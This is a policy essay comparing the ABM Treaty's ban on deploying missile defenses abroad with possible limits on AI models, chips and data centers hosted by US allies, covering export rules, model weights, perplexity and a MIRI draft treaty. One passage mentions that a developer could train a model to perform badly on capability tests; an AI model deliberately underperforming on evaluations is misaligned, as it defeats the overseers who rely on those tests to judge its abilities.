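In the 2020 test, the U.S. Navy fired an SM-3 Block IIA interceptor from a destroyer near Hawaii. Article V of the treaty would have prohibited the launch, because it banned sea-based ABM systems. The test would also have reclassified all Block IIAs held by other states or based abroad as ABM interceptors, because the treaty's definition included missiles "of a type tested in an ABM mode". The critics of the early joint research with Japan were right about the technology, although one successful intercept is far from a defense against Russia's arsenal.

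Japan had to relax its ban on arms exports in 2004 to join the work, and its agreement with Washington let it refuse transfers to third countries of the interceptor it had helped to design. In 2011 Tokyo said that it might allow such transfers. Transfers in this program were thus still restricted, but by an agreement with the ally that supplied the parts and no longer by a treaty with Russia.

Russia kept objecting after the treaty ended, though it could no longer accuse the United States of violating it. In 2019, when Norway was installing a newer radar at Vardø, the Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova predicted that the radar would become part of the American missile defense system and promised a response, The Moscow Times (2019) reported. Russia had made almost the same complaint in 2000.

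### Greenland and Golden Dome

Thule, which the United States renamed Pituffik Space Base in 2023, became important again with Golden Dome, President Donald Trump's plan for a layered missile defense of the whole United States. In January 2026 Trump wrote that American control of Greenland was "vital for the Golden Dome". Experts quoted in Defense One's *Trump’s Golden Dome excuse for Greenland grab is ‘detached from reality’* (2026) said that the existing agreements would probably allow the United States to expand its defenses there. American negotiators wanted to rewrite the agreement to remove any limits on their military presence, including the duty to consult, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026).

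The three governments signed a new amendment on September 22, 2026, which the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*. In the preamble they recognize a shared interest in American access to Greenland to defend the North Atlantic area and the American continent, "including through establishment of a Golden Dome defense system". The United States may modernize and expand Pituffik and open new defense areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, with details to be agreed. It may propose more areas later. If the governments cannot agree on one within 90 days, the proposal goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers.

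An interceptor site at Pituffik would clearly have breached Articles III and IX. The 2026 amendment declares a common purpose that the United States can cite, but it does not promise interceptors at any named place, and the new areas still depend on mutual agreement. It also reaffirms Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination, which matters after a winter in which Trump for a time refused to rule out force. According to Großwald's *United States, Denmark and Greenland Sign the 1951 Defence Agreement's Amendment* (2026), the amendment bars non-NATO installations and has no end date. Greenland therefore has less room than in 2004 to reopen the terms.

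Greenland's parliament approved the amendment on November 3, and the Danish parliament approved it on November 19 by 109 votes to 0, according to Inquisitr's *Denmark's parliament backs US-Greenland security pact 109-0* (2026). Mikkel Runge Olesen, a researcher at the Danish Institute for International Studies, still thought the gain had not been worth the damage to American relations with Europe, according to Rogelberg's *Trump is one step closer to his ‘Golden Dome’ in Greenland* (2026). The amendment takes effect once Denmark and Greenland formally notify Washington of the votes, which they had not done as of November 20.

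## AI computing and models hosted in allied countries

When the negotiators wrote Article IX, no American ally had a missile defense to give up. A similar limit on AI would affect existing arrangements, because American companies already run their models on computers in other countries and foreign governments use those models. As of early December 2026, no agreement between the United States and China restricts these arrangements. American export rules restrict some of them, mainly to keep advanced chips away from Chinese companies.

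An American company can run its models in a data center abroad, or a foreign company can buy American chips and run them itself. A foreign government or army can hold a copy of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and run the model on its own computers. Foreign users can also reach a model over the internet while the weights stay in the United States.

### Data centers abroad

The largest AI campus outside the United States is planned for Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Trump attended the unveiling of the 5-gigawatt project in May 2025. G42, the Emirati national AI company, leads the consortium. The campus's first big tenant is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 was to build and that OpenAI and the American software company Oracle were to run. The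 arrangement at Vardø was the reverse, since the United States owned that radar and Norwegians operated it.

The White House announced the project with conditions. The Emirates agreed to bring their security rules closer to American ones, to stop chips from being diverted to third parties, and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

The campus is still mostly a plan. In late October 2026, G42 expected the first 200 megawatts to start running before the end of the year, according to *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026). *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the Emirates were quietly revising the 5-gigawatt design because the war with Iran had made them reconsider how and where to build. Greenlanders had similarly worried that the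 Thule radar made them a target.

The main company in Saudi Arabia is Humain, which is backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. It plans more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion, according to the newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Humain says the work is on schedule despite the war.

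Projects in other countries differ mostly in who owns the buildings. The table lists one project per country as the companies announced it in 2025, with the American licensing rule as of December 2026. The sizes are targets, since companies often change such plans.

| Country | Site | Owner or builder | Intended operator or main customer | Planned size | US license needed to ship advanced chips there |
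|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | 1,000 MW | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Data center for xAI | Humain | xAI | 500 MW | Yes |
| Norway | Narvik | Nscale (British) and Aker (Norwegian) | OpenAI | 230 MW, 100,000 chips | No |
| Britain | Loughton | Nscale | Microsoft | 50 MW, about 23,000 chips | No |
| Japan | Sakai | SoftBank | SoftBank | 150 MW | No |
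| India | Visakhapatnam | Google with Indian partners | Google | About 1,000 MW | No |

The Norwegian figures imply about 2.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, Stargate UAE would hold around 430,000 chips when complete.

### Chips sold to foreign companies

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At 2.3 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips need about 80 megawatts, a little over 1 percent of what Humain wants to build. The Saudi company's plan therefore depends on many more American approvals, which gives Washington continuing influence over how Humain uses the chips it already has.

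A buyer that owns its chips can decide which models to run and which customers to serve, so it has more freedom than a landlord like G42 at Stargate UAE. The United States can enforce its conditions on such a buyer mainly by refusing the next shipment or punishing the company.

In October 2024 the United States tried to make such sales easier with a program that approved trusted foreign data centers in advance, so that exporters did not need a separate license for each shipment. The host government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024), a role that host countries did not have under the ABM Treaty.

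### Copies of model weights

Weights are much easier to move than chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a single drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry it abroad in about 13 minutes:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

An American company that runs a model in a foreign data center has to put the weights there. It can encrypt them on disk and on the way to the chip, but the chip has to decrypt them to compute. OpenAI could keep sole control of its software in Abu Dhabi and still have a copy of its model inside a building that an Emirati company owns.

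Allied militaries can also keep model weights on their own systems. Meta lets anyone download the weights of its Llama models, but its license forbade military use. Meta made an exception for American defense agencies in November 2024 and extended it in September 2025 to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the European Union's institutions. The change removed only a legal barrier, since those armies could already download the files. Meta cannot take the weights back or see how an army uses them.

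Google offers a more controlled version, selling its Gemini models for use on servers on the customer's premises with no internet connection. In November 2025 it announced a contract to supply NATO's communications agency with disconnected servers for the alliance's analysis and training center in Poland. If the agency runs Gemini on them, the weights are inside an allied military facility. Google can design the system so that operators can use the model without copying it, but it cannot monitor the servers remotely.

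### Access over the internet

Most foreign users of AI send requests to a company's servers and receive answers, without having the chips or model weights. American regulators have long held that this is not an export if the software stays on an American server and foreign users cannot download it or receive its code, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

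The companies therefore set most of the conditions on access. Anthropic, for example, has refused since September 2025 to serve businesses that are majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. A company can also cut off a customer at once, which it cannot do to someone who has downloaded the model's weights.

Remote access can still tie a government closely to a foreign supplier. Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and that funds in the region are reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The Emirates could end up as OpenAI's customer, landlord and shareholder at once. Once Stargate UAE is running, OpenAI can move a ministry's requests to servers there without the ministry noticing,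 so remote access can turn into hosting abroad.

### American rules on chips and weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses most commercial technology exports for the Commerce Department, began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have applied worldwide, in its last days in January 2025. Close allies would have had almost unlimited access to chips, while most other countries would have faced caps. The rule also created the first export control on model weights, covering the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

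The rule never took full effect. Industry and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rescission also removed the export category for model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

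The United States now has no export control specifically on model weights. Embargoes and restrictions on certain military users still apply, but an American company can generally put the weights of a commercial model on a server in Norway without a license. The ABM Treaty was stricter about designs because of Agreed Statement G.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, contains the current rules for chips. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to countries under American arms embargoes, including China, and to some other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. The requirement applies to American companies too. In 2025 Microsoft needed licenses to ship chips to its own data centers in the Emirates.

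The Bureau also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China. In those five countries, it exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the shipments. So Microsoft can generally supply its own data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips.

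The Bureau threatened consequences for governments as well as companies. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new license requirements. The five countries did not agree to this. They bear the risk of hosting American technology, much as Denmark and Norway did when they hosted American radars, but the pressure on them comes from the United States rather than its rival.

### Chinese companies' computing outside China

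Until November 2026, American rules treated buying a chip very differently from renting one. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with Chinese headquarters, even if the chips were going to its subsidiary in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed this in guidance on May 31. But the bureau had concluded in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover selling computing power over a network, and it repeated that view in 2014.

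A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that it could not buy. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian telecom company's data center in Jakarta. Blackwell chips were better than any the United States would license for China itself. In January 2026 the Bureau began to consider licenses for Nvidia's older H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

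The November 2026 rule closes much of this gap. A license is necessary for advanced chips going to a data center anywhere, including in Britain or Japan, if the exporter knows that the data center will supply "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters. The line is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800:

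12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is about one megawatt, or a thousandth of Stargate UAE. INF Tech's chips, at roughly 40,000 each, would have totaled almost eight times the threshold.

Operators must count data centers networked to work as one together, and they need a license if they start serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. But a Chinese company could get 7,000 H200s by renting 700 from each of ten unconnected providers, and each provider would stay below the threshold if it had no other Chinese customers. The Bureau also exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users. An online retailer could claim the exemption for chips that also suit other work, so regulators will have to learn what a customer is computing as well as how much.

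Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Morrison Foerster called some of the Bureau's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". The Bureau is taking comments until January 19 and may change the details. It says in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop companies from using third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. Article IX was similarly meant to stop the parties from using other countries to get around the ABM Treaty's limits.

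### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first formal dialogue on AI in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After the visit, each government published its own account of the result. Both accounts described a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, where the Chinese text uses "AI", so the talks also cover ordinary AI systems.

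In November Bessent said the next round, in Shenzhen, would cover testing methods and the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both would help the two sides handle an accident without requiring either government to disclose or limit the computers that it or its companies use.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new chip rule took effect. Trump told NBC that they favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump rejected global AI regulation the same day, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

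The most specific result was an agreement between the two presidents, as Bessent described it afterward, that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said this covered "any military decisions" and then "major military actions", and the second wording could exclude most uses of AI in a war. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed more narrowly to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Either promise would apply to Chinese and American commanders wherever the computers were, so neither affects hosting.

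China has had more success in bargaining over American export controls. In 2025, as part of a trade truce, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its restrictions on listed companies to the firms they own. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. The pause limits what Washington may do to Chinese companies but does not restrict either country's AI. Disputes over AI chips remained unresolved after Shenzhen, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and the two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

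## How a ban like Article IX would apply to AI hosted by allies

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap AI training and copied Article IX into the agreement. Each would promise not to transfer the limited items to other states or deploy them outside its own territory, and a version of Agreed Statement G would extend the transfer ban to designs. Britain, Japan, Norway and the United Arab Emirates would stay outside the treaty, as American allies did in 1972.

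*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts of an AI treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI could kill everyone. The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². These thresholds are useful for testing a ban modeled on Article IX, although the draft handles foreign sites quite differently.

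The ABM Treaty let each side keep a small missile defense, so each had equipment it could have sold or stationed abroad. An AI treaty might similarly leave each country a small quota of AI above the treaty's cap. If it allowed none, a transfer ban would cover only models that companies had trained before the treaty and computers that could train new ones.

### What would count as the limited item

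The 1972 negotiators could name three kinds of hardware and ask whether a new device did the same job as one of them. That test fails for AI chips, because the same chip can answer customers' questions during the day and help train a new model at night. A treaty could instead limit clusters of chips above a set size, models trained with more than a set amount of computing, or models above a set level of ability.

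Scher and colleagues limit both clusters and training runs. Their draft covers any set of chips, in one place or networked to work together, with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The number follows from the training limits. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in training, so:

16 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 63 million seconds ≈ 10²⁴ operations

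A cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would need two years to reach the ban's threshold and about a week to reach 10²².

A 16-chip threshold makes sense if owners of larger clusters only have to declare them and admit inspectors. In a ban modeled on Article IX, it would stop an American bank from running 17 H100s in London. A ban on foreign deployment would need a much higher threshold, perhaps 10,000 chips, but companies could then build several clusters just below it and connect them later.

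Training compute is the closest counterpart to a radar's potential. Each is calculated by multiplying quantities that an engineer can check, and drafters could base a limit on either one on a real system that worried them. In 1972 that system was the smaller radar at Grand Forks. Scher and colleagues set their cap slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

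A radar with a potential of three million could detect missiles at about the same range in 2002 as in 1972, but the same amount of computing produces a better model every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, three years after signing, a training run at the cap could match one that would have taken 27 times as much computing at signing, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. This is why their draft also restricts research and lets a technical body lower the thresholds at short notice.

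Looser caps have already become outdated. The Biden administration's short-lived control on model weights started at 10²⁶ training operations. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year took less than that to train, and many of them far less, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. A treaty that banned transfers only above 10²⁶ would have let Anthropic transfer most of its 2026 models to any ally.

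### Perplexity and other measures of ability

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they propose limiting computing instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested another measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

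At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Then:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a loss of 1.39 has a perplexity of 4, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

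In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that Pachocki had suggested labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, with each lab waiting at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in reply and explained why they make a poor basis for a limit. Loss reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practices tasks and the developer rewards success.

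*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A treaty that relied on perplexity alone would have treated those models as near equals. In its reply, Anthropic also worried that a cap on pretraining would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

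Perplexity does have one advantage over computing, noted by an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Much of the recent progress has come from using computing more efficiently, which shows up in perplexity but not in a count of operations.

Two governments could not simply compare their companies' published loss figures. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A treaty would need a common test text that no developer had seen, scored per character because models split text into tokens differently. The governments would also have to agree on whose staff would run a rival's best model through the test.

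Under a ban modeled on Article IX, a government could check a model's perplexity before letting a company send it to an ally. But perplexity would not help the government decide which foreign data centers to forbid, because a data center has no perplexity score until someone trains a model there.

Tests of finished models come closer to the ABM Treaty's phrase "of a type tested in an ABM mode". A treaty could cover every model above a set score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But such scores are becoming less dependable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A developer that wanted a low score could also train its model to do badly on the tests.

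The words "of a type" would have harsher effects for AI than they did in 1972. If a test had made the Nike Hercules count as an ABM component, the U.S. Army could have shipped its batteries home from West Germany. One new evaluation could likewise bring an AI model under the ban, and every ally with a copy would then hold a forbidden item. The company that supplied the model could ask the allies to delete their copies but could never be sure they had.

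### Whether a company's data center is its state's deployment

Only governments deployed missile defenses, so the drafters of Article IX did not have to decide whose deployments counted. But companies own most large AI data centers. Under general international law, a state is not responsible for a company's acts merely because the company is headquartered there, though it is if the company follows the state's instructions or acts under its control. A word-for-word copy of Article IX would therefore not cover nearly any of the projects in the Gulf, Europe and Asia.

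Scher and colleagues would have each party promise not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to train above the cap. That works well inside one country, but it is less clear who has jurisdiction over Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to run. The Emirates regulate what happens on their soil, while the United States regulates American companies and attaches conditions to American chips. Either government could claim authority over the site, or deny having it if someone trained a forbidden model there.

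A treaty could settle the matter with one test, such as who owns the building, who runs the computers or where the operator has its headquarters, but each would be easy to get around. If the test were the operator's nationality, OpenAI could have an Emirati contractor run the site and remain the site's main customer.

It mattered little who owned the radar at Vardø, because Article IX barred both deployment and transfer. For the same to be true of a data center in Abu Dhabi, the clause would also have to cover transfers to companies. G42 isn't a state, so selling it a forbidden cluster would not be a transfer "to other States". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) avoids this problem by covering every kind of recipient, and an AI treaty would need similar wording.

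### Weights, answers and rented computers

A ban like Article IX that covered companies would bar an American company from transferring a model above the cap to an ally or deploying it abroad. Giving the weights to an allied ministry would be a transfer. Loading them onto the company's own servers in Norway would be deployment abroad, even if no Norwegian ever had access to the file.

Answers from a model are more like the warning data that the United States shared with its allies while keeping the satellites. An ally could still use a covered model over the internet as long as the weights stayed in Texas. This would preserve most of what allied businesses now get from American AI.

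Renting chips is harder to classify. If an ally rented a cluster in Texas and trained its own model there, the United States would have broken the cap itself by permitting the run on its territory. But neither half of Article IX would clearly apply if the treaty limited models and not clusters, and the ally rented from an American company's data center in Malaysia. No covered model would have left the United States, and the training would have taken place outside the country.

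A company that publishes a model's weights gives them to every state at once, so the ban would have to prohibit publishing models above the threshold. It would come too late for older models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations as of mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using those already published. Their draft instead forbids large modifications by capping further training of older models at 10²³ operations.

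Article IX did not address transfers from other states, but this gap was small in 1972 because Article III limited deployment no matter who had built the equipment. A treaty that capped only AI training would have no similar limit on use. An ally outside the treaty could train a model far above the cap and sell the weights to an American company, which would not break the treaty because it had trained nothing. To prevent this, the treaty would also have to limit receiving or running such models. Scher and colleagues focus on training because they expect controls on running models to be more invasive.

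### Training methods, code and distillation

The phrase "specially worked out" in Agreed Statement G suited drawings that fitted only one kind of weapon, but training code is rarely so specialized. A developer can use the same program for training runs of 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations by changing some settings and adding chips, so it could honestly say it had not worked out the program specially for the larger model. The phrase would probably apply to a covered model's exact settings, the list of its training data and the engineers' notes on problems during the run. It would not apply to the general methods, which may well be worth more to an ally.

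Scher and colleagues judge research by its effect rather than its purpose. Their draft restricts work that would greatly improve general-purpose models or cut the computing they need, as well as work on better AI chips and on training spread across many small sites. Parties may not assist prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing. The drafters wanted to hold every state responsible when, for example, a company in one country hires someone in a second who operates chips in a third. This ban on assistance is much closer to the NPT's than to Statement G. It would also affect universities in allied countries, and the drafters write that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

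Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model can pick up much of the stronger model's skill even though its developer never sees the stronger model's weights, code or original training data. The wording of Statement G would not cover distillation, because an answer to a chemistry question, for example, does not describe how to build an AI model.

A cap on computing might not catch it either. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose that an ally takes a published model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains it further on 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers:

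6 × 10¹¹ parameters × 10¹⁰ tokens = 6 × 10²¹ operations

This is below even the 10²² at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring, and the answers would fill only about 40 gigabytes. A treaty could forbid companies to sell answers for this purpose, but the seller would have to work out which customers were training models. It might notice millions of similar questions from linked accounts, but it would have more trouble detecting an allied government with a large contract and many legitimate reasons to ask. Because distillation spreads existing ability more than it creates new ability, the loophole matters less for a treaty meant to keep the most advanced AI from becoming more capable than for one meant to keep other countries from obtaining models.

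### Three cases with numbers

Cluster sizes in the cases below are measured in H100 equivalents. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling. A newer chip with an official performance rating of 40,000 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s and needs about 2.3 kilowatts. The times are for the whole cluster working on a single run.

| Cluster | H100 equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
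|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unmonitored cluster in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| Allied data center when the treaty starts, 14 megawatts | 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| The same building and power with newer chips | 15,400 | 18 hours | 76 days |
| The same building with newer chips and 50 megawatts | 55,000 | 5 hours | 21 days |
| 35,000 newer chips sold to an ally | 88,500 | 3 hours | 13 days |

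Suppose an AI treaty bans new covered clusters abroad but exempts existing ones, as Article VI of the ABM Treaty did with warning radars. An American company has 10,000 H100s in Britain when the treaty takes effect, and two years later it wants to install newer chips in the same building. If the exemption protects the site, as the United States argued about Thule, the company may do this and may also bring in a bigger power line, which would raise the cluster to more than five times its original computing power. If the exemption protects only the original equipment, the site closes when the original chips wear out.

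Disputes over replacing equipment at exempt sites would arise much sooner than in Greenland, because Thule's old antennas lasted 27 years and AI chips usually last only a few. The drafters could avoid these disputes by capping each site's total performance. The company could then replace its 10,000 H100s with about 4,000 of the newer chips, which would need 9 megawatts instead of 14. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before any transfer of chips and an updated register every 90 days, which would at least make a refit hard to deny.

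**A model copied to an ally's military.** An American company gives an allied army a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The ban would forbid the copy if its threshold were 10²⁴ operations and allow it if the threshold were 10²⁶. If the model has a trillion parameters, its weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes of chip memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, so the army can run the model on two ordinary eight-chip servers. Under the draft, no one would have to declare a cluster that small, so only a rule about the model itself would apply.

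Locking the servers so that soldiers could use the model but not copy it would still breach the ban, because the company would have deployed the model abroad. The army could instead use the model over the internet, but armies want systems that work when the connection fails. Satellite photographs would not reveal the breach, so China would depend on spies, published contracts or an informer. The breach might also do China little harm. As with the Arrow interceptor in Israel, the ally would benefit without helping the United States exceed its own limits, unless the army used the model to design better models.

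**An ally that trains its own model.** In 2025 the United States let G42 and Humain each buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips, which are rated at 40,000 or more per chip. Either company's full purchase would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three hours and 10²⁶ in less than two weeks, if the company used the chips for nothing else.

If the treaty limits clusters, selling these chips to an ally is a forbidden transfer, although the seller could split the order among several small buyers. If the treaty limits only models, the sale is legal. The ally never signed, so its training run doesn't violate the treaty either. American engineers could advise on the run, because Article IX had no ban on assistance, and an American company could buy the finished model. A copy of Article IX would fail worst in this case. An AI treaty would need to include the promise the Pentagon made to Congress in 1985 not to use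 allies to get around the limits.

### How existing proposals treat other countries

Scher and colleagues want host countries to join the treaty, which would resolve most of these questions. Each party would have to declare the clusters on its territory, whoever owned them, and open them to inspection. Chip sales between parties would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to countries outside the treaty a presumption of denial. Sales of chipmaking equipment would face stricter rules even between parties, because a factory can keep making chips for years after its owner leaves the treaty.

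They think a deal between Washington and Beijing alone would not last. They estimate that an American pause would hold for around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause for perhaps a couple of years before the next country did. The short duration of these pauses is the best argument for some rule on third countries. In the 1970s an ally would have needed a lot of help to build a missile defense that could upset the balance between the superpowers, whereas an ally's AI program could become a competitor in its own right.

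Countries that refused to join the treaty would lose access to new chips, but they could still rent computing inside member countries, where inspectors would watch for forbidden training. The drafters note that members could cut off this access too. As a last resort, the draft would allow sabotage and military strikes against any state trying to build superintelligence. In a later post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could make such a treaty work even if some countries didn't join.

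For an ally, these terms are stricter than anything in the ABM Treaty, which did not limit what Britain and Japan could build. The draft gives the United States and China the only initial seats on its executive council. Only the council can adopt amendments, though other members can recommend them. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and send its large clusters and chipmaking machines abroad or disable them.

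Two details in the draft are the opposite of Article IX. The drafters mention moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, so that other parties could seize or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. Negotiators in 1972 saw foreign sites as a way to cheat, but here they would serve as a guarantee. For Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, the drafters suggest an arrangement like the one for its nuclear plants, where Taiwan accepts international inspections without being a party to the NPT.

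### Where the comparison with missile defense fails

A radar in Greenland was valuable because of its location, but a data center can train the same model in Abu Dhabi as in Texas. The only good reason to ban AI sites abroad is that they might go uncounted or uninspected, and that reason no longer applies if the host country counts them and admits inspectors. The case for applying Article IX's ban on foreign deployment to AI is therefore weaker than the case for applying its ban on transfers.

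Inspection would also have to reveal more than it did in the 1970s. The largest data centers are about as easy to find as a ten-story radar. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. But while the direction the Krasnoyarsk radar faced gave away its purpose, the outside of a data center reveals little about the work its chips are doing.

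Inspectors therefore need access to the inside of the site. Training a model needs faster links between chips than running one does, so inspectors could require slow connections at sites that were supposed only to run existing models. Monitors built into the chips might eventually allow remote checks, but Scher and colleagues expect versions that can resist tampering by a capable state to take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would have inspectors stay on site or have the chips switched off. An allied host would have to let Chinese officials into a building full of its own companies' secrets, and the record of allies granting such access is mixed. Soviet experts visited Thule and Fylingdales in 1990, but Norway turned Russian inspectors away from Vardø ten years later.

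AI models are also easier to copy than interceptors. A government that sold an interceptor had one fewer and needed months to build another, which left evidence of the sale. A company can copy a model's weights in minutes and keep the original. Negotiators could count launchers at Grand Forks, but a limit on the number of copies of a model would mean very little.

Some allies also have their own AI programs, such as that of the French company Mistral, and some of their engineers know as much as American engineers. Statement G rested on the assumption that the two superpowers had knowledge their allies lacked. That was a fair assumption about missile defense in 1972, but it holds for AI only at the frontier.

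### The case against such a ban

Allies would object that the ban took away something they already had. No ally had missile defenses in 1972, but Britain had Polaris missiles, and the United States kept those out of any similar ban. AI looks more like Polaris in this respect. Britain, Norway, Japan and the Emirates have cluster projects planned or under way, and their ministries use American models. A ban on foreign clusters would cancel much of this under a treaty they had not negotiated.

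Allies could also point to the NPT, which promised countries that gave up nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology. A plain copy of Article IX would offer allies nothing in return. Scher and colleagues borrowed the NPT's bargain for this reason. Their preamble refers to preserving access to the benefits of AI, and a country that joined could keep its chips and run existing models on them. That is a better offer than a flat ban, but the country would still depend on decisions by a council dominated by the United States and China.

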